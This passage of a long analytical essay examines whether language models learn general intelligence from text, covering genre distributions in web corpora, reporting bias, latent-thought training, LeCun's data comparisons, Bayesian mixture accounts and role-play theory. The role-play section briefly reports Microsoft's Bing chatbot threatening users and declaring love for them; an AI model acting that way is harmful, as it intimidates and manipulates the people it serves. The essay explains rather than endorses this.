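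Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, give the proportions for its 48,452 pages. Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, used software to label a far larger collection, which they had extracted from web crawls as training material for language models. These are the shares for English:

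| Register | CORE, labelled by people | HPLT, labelled by software |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative (news, stories, many blogs) | 36.5% | 18.1% |
| Informational description (encyclopaedias, information sites) | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| Interactive discussion (forums) | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| How-to and instructions | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Informational persuasion (advertising, sales pages) | 2.8% | 10.8% |
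| Lyrical (songs, poems) | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Machine translation | not a category | 3.3% |
| More than one register | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| No register assigned | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The two columns differ considerably, partly because of the labelling and partly because of how each team gathered its pages. Sales pages, for instance, make up under 3% of CORE but 20% of the Finnish collection and 24% of the French one that Repo and colleagues compared with it. They suspect that such differences come from how people compiled the data. A model can learn only the genre mix of a particular corpus, because "the web" has no single mix.

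About 13% of the pages in CORE and 26% of the documents in HPLT have no single register. The HPLT figure depends on a threshold, because the software scores each document for every register and assigns every label that scores at least 0.4. The trained annotators who labelled the French and Swedish pages also had difficulty. Before they discussed the hard cases, they agreed at rates of 78% and 84%, on a measure that counts both missed and superfluous labels. The HPLT classifier scored 77% on the same kind of measure, averaged over five languages. These figures come from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but assigning registers seems about as hard for people as for software.

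Some pages mix genres by changing halfway, as when a recipe follows a long story about the cook's grandmother. Others do two jobs at once, such as a product review that also teaches the reader to use the product. Repo and colleagues therefore suggest that a continuous space may describe web pages better than a set of separate categories. This matters to the argument from genre because, if genres shade into one another, a model has seen many cases in between, which it could not have done if genres were entirely separate.

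Genre is also hard to separate from topic. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) gave several models a few labelled examples from two genres and asked them to classify new extracts. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time (chance is 50%) when the examples and extracts shared a topic, but only 68.8% when the examples came from other topics. Instructions to ignore topic and look at features such as tone, structure and purpose raised the latter figure to 76.0%.

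The basic prompts did not say that the categories were genres, so unclear instructions may have caused part of the drop. But explicit instructions reversed only a third of the drop for GPT-4o. Its ability to recognize reviews apparently depended on their topic.

### Who reads language models this way?

In *Bullshit Genres* (2023), the anthropologist Ilana Gershon wrote that people treat ChatGPT as a "genre machine". They asked it for wedding vows, court filings and screenplays, or for *Sesame Street* in the style of Allen Ginsberg's *Howl*, each a known form with new content. Like other linguistic anthropologists, she uses "genre" about as broadly as Bakhtin did, including everyday speech. For example, telling a stranger at a bus stop that the buses are always late is a complaint, and the stranger knows how to answer one.

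This is an observation about users, and it could be true even if the machine worked entirely differently. Gershon also makes a stronger claim, that nothing a language model outputs refers to the world. Her reason is that the model has only the surrounding text to work from, never a situation. She is turning Miller's point about genre into a limit on machines, and that needs more argument than an observation about wedding vows.

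Shalizi's 2026 outline first describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis. Researchers can measure how much individual training documents influenced a response, but models also produce text they could never have memorised. Shalizi argues that they can do this because they have learned formulas, including genres. Following a tradition means "not having to think for oneself", which is often an advantage, since nobody could work everything out from scratch. He concludes that generative AI is mechanised tradition.

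The formulas help readers as well as writers. Scientific papers in a field share a stereotyped layout, and Shalizi points out that this lets a reader check which reagents the researchers used without hunting for them. A model that has learned the layout has learned something useful, but he thinks it may lack whatever lay behind the external forms.

Models imitate forms well. Ben Recht, in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), describes an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin that used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They asked 186 people whether the published English version or an AI version better captured a given style. Without labels, people chose the AI version 55% of the time. When the labels were swapped, people chose the version they wrongly believed to be human 62% of the time.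 Recht gives little weight to surveys like this, and a 55% preference is slight, but these results make it hard to argue that the model had missed the conventions.

Shalizi also wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. The paper argues that large models are a new means of using information that other people have accumulated, as writing and print once were, and that people should not view them primarily as intelligent agents. To explain the word "social", Shalizi says that someone who has a chatbot write a job application letter is entering into a relationship, through the machine, with the hundreds or thousands of people who wrote such letters before.

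Farrell develops the comparison with oral poets in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*. The folklorist Albert Lord studied Yugoslav singers who built very long epics out of stock scenes and phrases instead of memorising them word for word. Singers kept reusing phrases that fitted the metre, and Farrell sees a similar thrift in language models, which favour common patterns over rare ones. Unlike a model, a singer watches the audience and cuts the story short when people get restless. Farrell compares the model to the tradition of songs rather than to the singer. He also suspects there are "sharp limits" to how well models can apply what they have compressed to unexpected challenges.

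The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, accepts most of this description but not the disappointment that often comes with it. He notes that the past decade's progress came from models learning to imitate huge and varied collections, not from discovering a core of intelligence that then gave rise to particular skills. He isn't sure that absolutely general intelligence exists, and he doesn't regard culture as a poor substitute for it. He thinks models let people manipulate both texts and the genres and habits of thought that produce them. He imagines researchers training models on different genres or historical periods and comparing them like points on a map.

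Leif Weatherby goes further in *Language Machines* (2025), attacking what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of defining the human as whatever machines cannot yet do. In Farrell's summary, such humanists ignore the large systems that produce culture, above all language. If that is right, it makes little sense to contrast a person who thinks with a model that merely follows conventions, because the person depends on the same system of language.

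So one can read models as repositories of genre without expecting them to fail at anything in particular. Gershon writes mainly about users, Underwood writes about what the technology is good for, and Weatherby would dispute the contrast that a forecast of failure would rely on. The closest things to a forecast are Farrell's suspicion and a remark near the end of Shalizi's outline that models often learn short-cuts which "work very badly out-of-distribution", meaning on cases unlike those in training.

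### The argument step by step

The argument below is a reconstruction. None of these writers states it in this form, and some of them would reject it.

1. People wrote the texts in the corpus for particular purposes, following the conventions of one or more genres.
2. These conventions settle much of what comes next in a text. They affect the wording, but also which facts the writer mentions, in what order, and which steps of the reasoning appear on the page.
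3. Pretraining changes a model only so as to make it better at predicting such texts. It favours whatever lowers the loss most easily, whether or not this resembles the writer's thinking.
4. For most of the loss that training actually removes, the easiest way is to learn the conventions and the content that usually goes with them, rather than a general method of working things out.
5. Conventions are a guide only in situations like the ones for which people developed them.
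6. Therefore a model that has learned from text should do well on tasks that some established genre covers, and worse the further a task is from all of them, even when the corpus contains the necessary facts and people find the task no harder.

The work on genre supports steps 1 and 2, though many pages belong to several genres or don't clearly belong to any. Step 3 describes how training works, and step 5 more or less follows from what a convention is. Whether the argument from genre succeeds depends almost entirely on step 4, which genre theory can't establish because it is a claim about what training does in practice. According to the scaling argument, step 4 is false, at least for the last part of the loss.

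The conclusion can be tested by giving a model both the mountain hut warden's question about disinfecting her instruments and a standard physics examination question that requires the same facts and the same inference. If the model gets only the examination question right, the argument from genre gains some support. If it gets both wrong, it may not know enough. People would have to answer both questions too, because Bakhtin's lecturer also does worse outside the genres he has practised, and we don't conclude from this that he cannot think.

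### Three objections

Human minds produced genres, so a model that learns a genre may learn some of the thinking along with the form. For example, by convention each line of a mathematical proof should follow from earlier ones, and a model can't keep to that convention reliably without producing valid steps.

A defender can reply with Barzun's example of the alphabet, which Shalizi quotes. Inventing it took successive acts of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. A form can preserve the results of thinking so that later users don't have to repeat it. This reply works well for the alphabet and for application letters but poorly for proofs, because each new proof has to be valid in its own right and earlier reasoning may not help.

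Farrell does try to extend the same explanation to harder cases. He suggests that programming and even mathematical olympiads suit language models because they largely involve applying a common formula to a particular problem. But finding the right formula is a large part of what people ordinarily call intelligence. The economist Brad DeLong similarly writes, in notes he added to Shalizi's outline, that choosing which earlier thinker or model to adopt is often the hardest part. If "following a convention" includes making that choice well, the argument from genre no longer predicts much of a weakness. The argument is stronger if its proponents concede that some conventions require the writer to be right, and expect failures mainly where a text only has to look right.

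Another objection is that the genres all describe the same world. A model that stored the fact about boiling water once could use it to predict the textbook, the recipe and the forum reply, and might then be able to use it to answer the warden's question, which belongs to none of those genres. The same goes for the moon and the tides in janus's argument. On this view, the variety of genres reveals the shared facts, because they stay the same when the conventions change.

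This shows that learning the shared fact would help, but not that training finds it. In his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (begun in 2023), Shalizi gives an example of a predictor that keeps improving without ever finding the simple rule behind its data. The data is an endless string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Predicting it as well as possible only requires remembering whether the current block has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. A predictor that sees only the last 1,000 symbols and retains nothing else can do very well by treating each long context as a special case, and one that sees 3,000 symbols can do better still with more special cases. But neither ever switches to the simple rule, because the rule needs one bit of memory that lasts indefinitely, which these predictors don't have.

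Language models also have a limited window, so Shalizi thinks the example applies to them in principle, though he says he has no idea what it implies in practice. (A model that could write notes to itself might carry the missing bit in its own text.) The example shows that loss can fall as a model learns an ever longer list of special cases. Step 4 requires this to be possible, but the example doesn't show that it happens with English.

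In the same notebook, Shalizi concedes a good deal to the other side, though he is about as unimpressed by talk of machine minds as anyone in this debate. If a predictor gets the probabilities of the next symbol right, and can update its internal state from the previous state and the latest symbol, then it also gets the probabilities right as far ahead as one likes. Finding the smallest such predictor reveals a lot about the process that generated the symbols. He therefore calls predicting the next symbol "a very powerful goal", and regards it as an open and important question whether current models do anything of the kind. Researchers can investigate whether real models keep one copy of a fact or several habits of phrasing by examining the models. Facts that appear in no genre are a different problem, since comparing genres cannot recover them.

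The remaining objection is that the scaling argument never assumed that text was uniform. Gwern wanted a web-sized corpus because it contains so many kinds of problem. A good predictor has to identify the kind of text it is predicting, so a scaling enthusiast should expect a model to be sensitive to genre, and evidence of that sensitivity favours neither side. A larger corpus also leaves fewer tasks that are unlike every genre it contains. Even the rare registers are large. The collection behind *Register Always Matters* has about 20 billion tokens of songs and poems in English, and 100 billion of recipes and instructions.

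A defender of the argument from genre can accept all of this and answer that the genres must still leave some tasks uncovered. That may well be true, but the defender has to say which tasks before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the argument can survive any result. If a model fails a task, the defender can say that no genre covered it. If the model succeeds, the defender can usually find some combination of genres that did, as with *Sesame Street* and *Howl*.

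Biber's dimensions can't settle this, since they measure grammar. They might place the warden's question next to thousands of ordinary forum posts, even if nobody in the corpus had ever faced her problem. A fair test needs a measure, chosen in advance, of how far a task is from the purposes and problems people have written about.

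## What does writing leave out?

A writer with a purpose also has reasons to leave things out. A recipe for boiled eggs doesn't mention that eggs have shells, or how many eggs its author spoiled before settling on eight minutes. A recipe writer who says to fry something "until golden" assumes the cook can see the color. Comparing many kinds of text can recover a fact that each hints at, but not one that every writer had a reason to omit. These omissions matter for the information claim, that text contains enough to learn general intelligence from.

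### What everybody already knows

People rarely state the obvious, which distorts text in a way researchers call "reporting bias". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik and colleagues, 2021) traces this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) credits Gordon and Van Durme with pointing out in 2013 that the bias is a problem for language models, because people write disproportionately about the unusual.

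Suppose people come across 10,000 bananas, of which 9,000 are yellow and 1,000 are green. They mention the colour of a yellow banana one time in 1,000 and the colour of a green one, which is more surprising, one time in 20. (All these numbers are invented.) The resulting text contains "yellow banana" 9 times and "green banana" 50 times. A model that learned only from these phrases would fill the gap in "the ___ banana" with "green" 85% of the time. That is an excellent prediction of the text and a false picture of bananas, so lowering the loss on these phrases would not help. To get the true proportions back, one has to divide by how often people mention each colour:

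yellow: 9 ÷ (1/1,000) = 9,000
green: 50 ÷ (1/20) = 1,000

The 59 phrases don't show those rates, but other text contains clues, such as a toddler's picture book, the paint name "banana yellow", or a shopper's complaint that the bananas are "still green".

Colour is a convenient test of what writing leaves out because people agree on most of the answers. Shwartz and Choi (2020) had two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill the gap in sentences like "The ___ banana is tasty". They took the correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, but Paik and colleagues objected that those pairs also suffer from reporting bias. Paik and colleagues sorted objects by whether they typically have one colour, two to four colours, or any colour at all. In large collections of text, writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for the others.

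Studies had repeatedly found that small models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. Liu and colleagues tested whether much larger models do the same by asking GPT-3 and Google's PaLM about the typical colours of objects. To their surprise, the large models did significantly better than the small ones and came closer to human judgments. Liu and colleagues concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some types of reporting bias, namely those that come from which words tend to appear close together.

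This result favours the scaling argument, since the text contained the colours and larger models were better at extracting them. But an object's typical colour can be given in a single word, and somebody has usually written it down. Many obvious facts about how things move are harder to find in print.

If someone holds a sheet of paper level with both hands and lets go with the left, the left side drops while the right hand holds up the other. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, once suggested this example to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. When asked what would happen, ChatGPT said the paper would float towards the left hand. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), Kantrowitz recalled LeCun's explanation that hardly anyone writes about such things. Kantrowitz had since asked ChatGPT again, and it answered correctly.

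LeCun replied that OpenAI might have heard the question and trained the model on the answer, and that there are infinitely many more such questions. He could be right, but he could dismiss any correct answer to a published question in the same way. A better test would put a large set of new questions to a model trained only on text, because by 2025 the models behind ChatGPT had been trained on images as well.

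### The working behind the answer

Finished text usually leaves out how its author got there. A published proof seldom includes the approaches that failed. The introduction to a research article may present a gap that the researchers noticed only after they had a result that filled it. This could be a bigger problem for the scaling argument than missing colours, because the argument relies on models learning to think from the products of thinking.

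In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the thoughts that writing leaves out. They treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. One of their examples is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". To understand it, a reader has to know that GPT-4 learned from a huge amount of human writing and connect this to a caterpillar feeding before its metamorphosis. People also fill in such steps when they read a research paper, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason people learn from far less text than models do.

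Their method works like this:

1. Cut each document into chunks averaging about eight sentences.
2. Have a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to each chunk, given the text before it.
3. Insert this "latent thought" next to the chunk, between special markers. A coin flip decides whether it goes before the chunk, so that the model learns to use thoughts, or after it, so that the model learns to infer them.
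4. Train on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

If X is the original text and Z the thought behind it, ordinary pretraining learns the probability of X alone. This method learns the probability of the two together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

The last term is the probability of the text given the thought. When the thought contains the steps the text leaves out, the text should be easier to predict.

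The team tested this on TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. They continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages, with a budget of 8 billion tokens for each version. Then they tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
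| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with separate latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained with latent thoughts beat the one trained on about 17 times as much human writing. So, at least for mathematics, adding more text that omits the working is a poor substitute for supplying it.

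GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama and may simply have taught it some. The paraphrases help to check this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. They account for 13.6 of the 19.6 points gained on MATH, so most of the gain didn't require separate thoughts. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the MATH score fell to 22.4% and the GSM8K score to 20.2%, so it did help to have each thought next to the text it explained.

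They then reduced the teacher's role. TinyLlama trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for a separate 240 million tokens of text, and after that it wrote its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens. For each chunk it produced four candidates and picked one at random, with the odds weighted by

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The top of the fraction is large when a thought is simple and makes the chunk easy to predict. The bottom, q, is the probability that the model would generate that thought after seeing the chunk. Dividing by q stops the most predictable thoughts from being chosen merely because the model generates them often. The team then retrained the original TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used the new model to write better ones, and repeated the process.

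Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the team gave the models further training before the test. Gains on GSM8K levelled off after the second round. A small model can therefore recover some of the missing reasoning on its own, although these models needed GPT-4o-mini to get started.

The method recovers a plausible line of reasoning, which may not be the one the author followed. In one example, the page is a tutorial on a statistical method, and the thought generated by GPT-4o-mini is a neat textbook explanation, with no false starts, of why the first step is to subtract the mean. The tutorial's author may have thought this, or may have copied the step from another tutorial. The method arguably adds patient explanation, which is itself a familiar genre, to a corpus that had little of it.

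In mathematics this may not matter much, because any valid route to the answer is worth learning. It would matter more if the missing skill were noticing that an approach was not working. Some genres do show this skill, such as a forum thread in which someone tries three repairs before one works, or the successive versions of a computer program.

### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun's best-known argument is about the senses. A Chinese news report from November 2026, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), repeats it from a video clip that had circulated on X. (The title means "Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence".) LeCun compares the text used to train a typical large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

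text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes
vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that the figure of 2 megabytes per second assumes about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying roughly one byte per second. The IT之家 report rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes, although the text total comes near that only with 30 trillion tokens, the top of the report's range. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

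The report describes the interview as recent, but LeCun had gone through nearly the same calculation on Big Technology Podcast in March 2025. He made the comparison again in July 2026 at a conference in Paris, which Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, covered. By then he had left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build systems that learn how the physical world works. An earlier version is in the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, and it gave the child a much bigger lead:

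| | Slides, March 2024 | Podcast, March 2025 | Report, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Text | 20 TB | 90 TB | 60 TB |
| Both optic nerves, per second | 20 MB | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Vision by age four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB | 115 TB |
| Vision compared with text | 58 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |

Most of the change comes from the optic nerve, for which LeCun's later figure is a tenth of his earlier one. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had checked the earlier figure and found an estimate nearer 2 megabytes per second. In the slides, a child overtakes the model after 300 hours. With the 2026 numbers, the child takes about 8,300 hours, or just over two years of waking time.

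LeCun drew much the same conclusion when the ratio was 58 as when it was close to one, so his conclusion cannot depend much on the ratio. The ratio also compares raw bytes, which are a poor measure of information. The forum post adds that the information content of what a child sees is probably orders of magnitude lower than the byte count.

Text can be compressed too, and the scaling law gives a rough idea of how much. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, or 0.35 bytes, so a predictor that good could compress 60 terabytes of similar text to about 7. The visual data would have to compress by a factor of about 16 to reach the same size. That seems quite likely, since a child spends hours looking at the same rooms and the view barely changes from one moment to the next. But some compression has already happened in the retina, where more than 100 million light-sensitive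 cells feed about a million fibres. Without a good estimate of how much redundancy remains, nobody can say which source has more information.

LeCun's own account of learning also makes the byte count look irrelevant. He argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that intelligence depends on finding the information that is useful for prediction and discarding what nobody could predict. A physicist, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule. In a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he gives the example of a camera panning round a room, where no system could predict the texture of the carpet. A good learner should therefore discard much of the 115 terabytes.

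Redundancy has some use, however. If each moment were unrelated to the next, a child would have no pattern to learn. A ball that rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side provides very few new bits, but after seeing this enough times, the child expects hidden things to keep existing. LeCun says that babies have learned this and most other intuitive physics by about nine months, after taking in roughly 10 terabytes.

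The baby's data amounts to a sixth of the model's 60 terabytes of text. If a baby learns about gravity from less data than a language model gets, the baby's advantage must come from the kind of data or from the learner. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for both explanations.

The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the abilities of people who are blind from birth. They receive almost none of the 115 terabytes, yet they learn languages, prove theorems and run businesses. They know that bananas are usually yellow because other people have told them. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement, and he mentioned touch alongside vision on Big Technology Podcast. But then the amount of data passing through the optic nerve can't explain why people are intelligent.

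The example does not show that text alone would be enough either. A blind child drops things, bumps into furniture and finds out what happens. Learning from the results of actions is closer to what LeCun means by a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though it could be a simulated one. This argument does not depend on the number of terabytes. Its claim is that a learner needs to find out what follows from actions, including its own, and that descriptions of other people's actions leave out too much to replace that experience.

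Fridman asked whether language might already be compressed enough for a model to build an understanding of the physical world from it. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that it doesn't contain enough information. But the colour tests had already shown that large models could learn one perceptual fact from text after small ones had struggled, so the answer may depend on the part of the physical world in question.

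### Which gaps could more text fill?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, thinks the volume of text makes up for part of what writing leaves out. He estimates in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion. Someone reading day and night at 250 words per minute would need about 3,800 years to read that many. The text comes from billions of people, so a model that has never seen a sunrise can draw on more descriptions of sunrises than anyone could read.

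Ng admits that many researchers used to consider text too limited a source, partly because animals evolved intelligence without language. The animal example shows that intelligence doesn't require text, but it doesn't show whether text could be enough. Ng still calls the world seen only through text "impoverished" and claims only that the volume of text partly makes up for the lack of other data.

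More text can fill a gap only if the missing fact affects what people write. If bananas were blue, picture books, paint charts and complaints about unripe fruit would all be different. A large enough corpus therefore contains evidence about their colour, even if most sentences about bananas don't mention it. The same is true of many obvious facts, and it is probably why reporting bias about colour weakened as models grew.

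Writing records only some reasoning. Worked solutions, long forum arguments and debugging records all contain some, so more text of these kinds should help. Additional finished papers would help less, as the TinyLlama results suggest. People could also write down thoughts they now keep to themselves, although a physicist may be unable to say why one approach looked more promising than another.

Many bodily skills hardly affect what people write. If picking up a ripe tomato without bruising it took a slightly lighter grip than it really does, a few engineering papers would report different numbers, but almost every other sentence about tomatoes would stay the same. A model could not learn the right grip from a hundred times as many cookery books. It might learn it from a robot hand's measurements, which a developer could store as text, but those would come from a sensor, not from ordinary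 writing.

Writing also leaves out much of language itself. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* points out that text does not straightforwardly record tone of voice or gesture, and that people in conversation take turns, correct misunderstandings and keep track of what they both know. A novelist can add that a character said "lovely" through gritted teeth, but most transcripts record only the word. No sign language has a widely used written form. Of the 7,168 living languages in the paper's count, only 4,178 use a writing system, and more English text cannot supply the other 2,990.

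The same paper suggests that a child's far richer experience may contain as much information as a model's enormous training text, which would help explain why children seem to learn so efficiently. But it says researchers would first have to identify and measure what children take in, including the gestures and shared attention that LeCun's calculation leaves out.

How much the remaining gaps matter depends on what one expects of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues include visual processing among the ten areas in their definition, so a system with no access to images could not reach the 100% they require, however much it read. It could still do well in the other areas, and someone who is mainly interested in whether it can solve new problems posed in words might not care that it can't pick up objects.

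## Do models learn separate genres or one shared body of knowledge?

Facts that people write down, such as the lower boiling point of water on a mountain, tend to appear in more than one genre. It is still unclear whether a model stores such a fact once or learns to produce it separately in each genre.

nost leaned towards separate habits. In the samples he read, he saw no stable set of skills, only stretches of success and failure at imitating "ten thousand different kinds of people". They looked to him like the products of "barely-coupled subsystems". But he was judging from the output, and a model can produce uneven output for more than one reason.

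### Text as a mixture

The idea that a corpus consists of genres has a standard mathematical form, called a mixture:

p(text) = Σ p(g) × p(text | g)

The sum runs over all genres g, where p(g) is the genre's share of the corpus and p(text | g) is the probability of this text among texts of that genre. It's as if someone picked a genre at random, in proportion to its share, and then wrote something typical of it.

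The corpus rarely labels its genres, so a model has to work out the genre from the words so far. Bayes' rule says how:

p(g | context) = p(g) × p(context | g) / p(context)

The prediction for the next token is then an average over the genres, weighted by how likely each one now is:

p(next | context) = Σ p(g | context) × p(next | context, g)

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture like this to explain why a few examples in a prompt help a model do a task. Its hidden variable is a "concept", a broader term than genre. One example is the pattern of Wikipedia biographies, which typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". No real biography jumps from "German" to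 "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is unlikely under any concept, but it is less unlikely under this one than under the others.

Their proof compares the right concept with each rival. After n examples, the weight of a rival relative to the right concept is roughly

e^(n × r)

where r is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two concepts give to an example. If r is negative, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. For instance, if each example is half as probable under the rival, ten examples cut its relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. This works as long as each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

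The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts behind the training text. A supporter of the argument from genre would welcome the second assumption, because it limits the theory to explaining how a model recognizes a kind of text it was trained on.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial language built from such concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the concept structure of the training data. Larger models were better at it than smaller models with the same pretraining loss.

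The mixture formula is an idealisation, because real language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert estimates, cites evidence that they violate the "martingale property". Under this property, a Bayesian learner that now gives an event a probability of 70% must expect its probability after the next observation to be 70% on average. If it expected a different average, it should already have changed its estimate.

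### How a heading can raise a score

Suppose that answers to science questions appear in only two genres. Exam keys make up 20% of the corpus and are right 95% of the time. Forum posts make up the other 80% and are right half the time. (All these numbers are invented.) A model that has learned both genres perfectly, and samples its answers from its own predictions, will answer a bare question correctly 59% of the time:

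0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59

Now put the heading "Mark scheme" above the question. Say that 60% of exam keys have some such heading, and 5% of forum posts do. The probability that the text is an exam key rises from 20% to 75%:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

Expected accuracy rises with it:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 0.84

The heading contains no science, and the model itself hasn't changed. Its accuracy has risen by 25 percentage points only because it now predicts a better-informed kind of writer. A "lol" that was twelve times as common in forum posts as in exam keys would lower accuracy to 51%.

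Something similar happens with a real model, though the effect is smaller. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model on web pages, most of which had their website's address at the top. They then tested it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without giving it any solved examples. The model scored 54.7% on the plain questions, 60.9% when the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, appeared above each question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

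Made-up addresses also helped. The team wrote a suitable one for each of ten tests, such as "factquizmaster.com", and the model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The average score of a model of the same size that had trained without site names rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

### Runs of mistakes

The same arithmetic explains why a base model's mistakes tend to come in runs. The model can infer who is writing only from the text, so its own mistakes count as evidence. Suppose the model that has seen the heading "Mark scheme" gets the first question wrong. Wrong answers are ten times as common in forum posts as in exam keys (50% against 5%), so the probability that the text is an exam key falls from 75% to 23%, and expected accuracy on the next question drops from 84% to 60%.

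According to nost, a model can get half of a mathematics test wrong in several ways. People usually do so because they know only half the techniques or get tired. A model might be able to solve every problem but still fail those that say "solve for X" instead of "find X". It might also make a stray error and then keep making it, because a consistent student character would. nost thinks models are always playing a character in this sense.

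A model can also drift from one genre to another. nost found a GPT-3 sample that begins as a nearly word-for-word copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. It is accurate until the plot summary, which turns into fan fiction where Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing. The story then breaks off, and the sample ends with an unnamed reviewer recommending the film for its action and humour, followed by the word "Advertisements".

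The mixture explains much of this. An invented plot twist is very unlikely in an encyclopaedia but normal in fan fiction, so once the model had produced one, fan fiction became the better guess, and more invention followed. Each part is a reasonable continuation of the few sentences before it, but a predictor that weighed the whole context correctly would also give a low probability to an encyclopaedia article turning into fan fiction and then a review. nost calls the sample a failure because nobody would have written it, even as a joke. He also had to dig through many better samples to find it, so it isn't typical.

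### Role-play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) extend this idea from kinds of text to characters. A developer can make a simple chatbot by putting a hidden script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue, and the base model continues it as such a character would. A short script fits many characters, so Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a distribution over characters, which narrows and shifts as the conversation goes on.

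They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot produces answers that are consistent with the earlier ones, without having chosen anything. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then has the program generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. (A chatbot that wrote the object down in a hidden note would avoid this.)

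The account can explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened people and declared its love for them, as users reported in February 2023. Training text contains many rejected lovers and rogue computers, and a conversation can push the model towards imitating one of them. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that such replies do not reveal a hidden true self, because a base model doesn't have one.

Role-play works less well as an explanation for another of their examples, a chatbot that says France are the champions because its training ended before the 2022 World Cup final. They describe the chatbot as role-playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, but anything with out-of-date information would give the same answer, whether or not it was playing a part. Role-play is a useful explanation when the model has learned the right answer but the character would not give it, as with the forum posts.

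Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether a model contains separate representations of its characters. The mixture formula doesn't settle the question either, because it describes only what a model predicts. A model could make the same predictions with a separate store of facts for each genre or with one store for all of them, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which it has.

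### Finding genre inside a model

When a model processes a text, each layer computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to guess something about the text from these numbers alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

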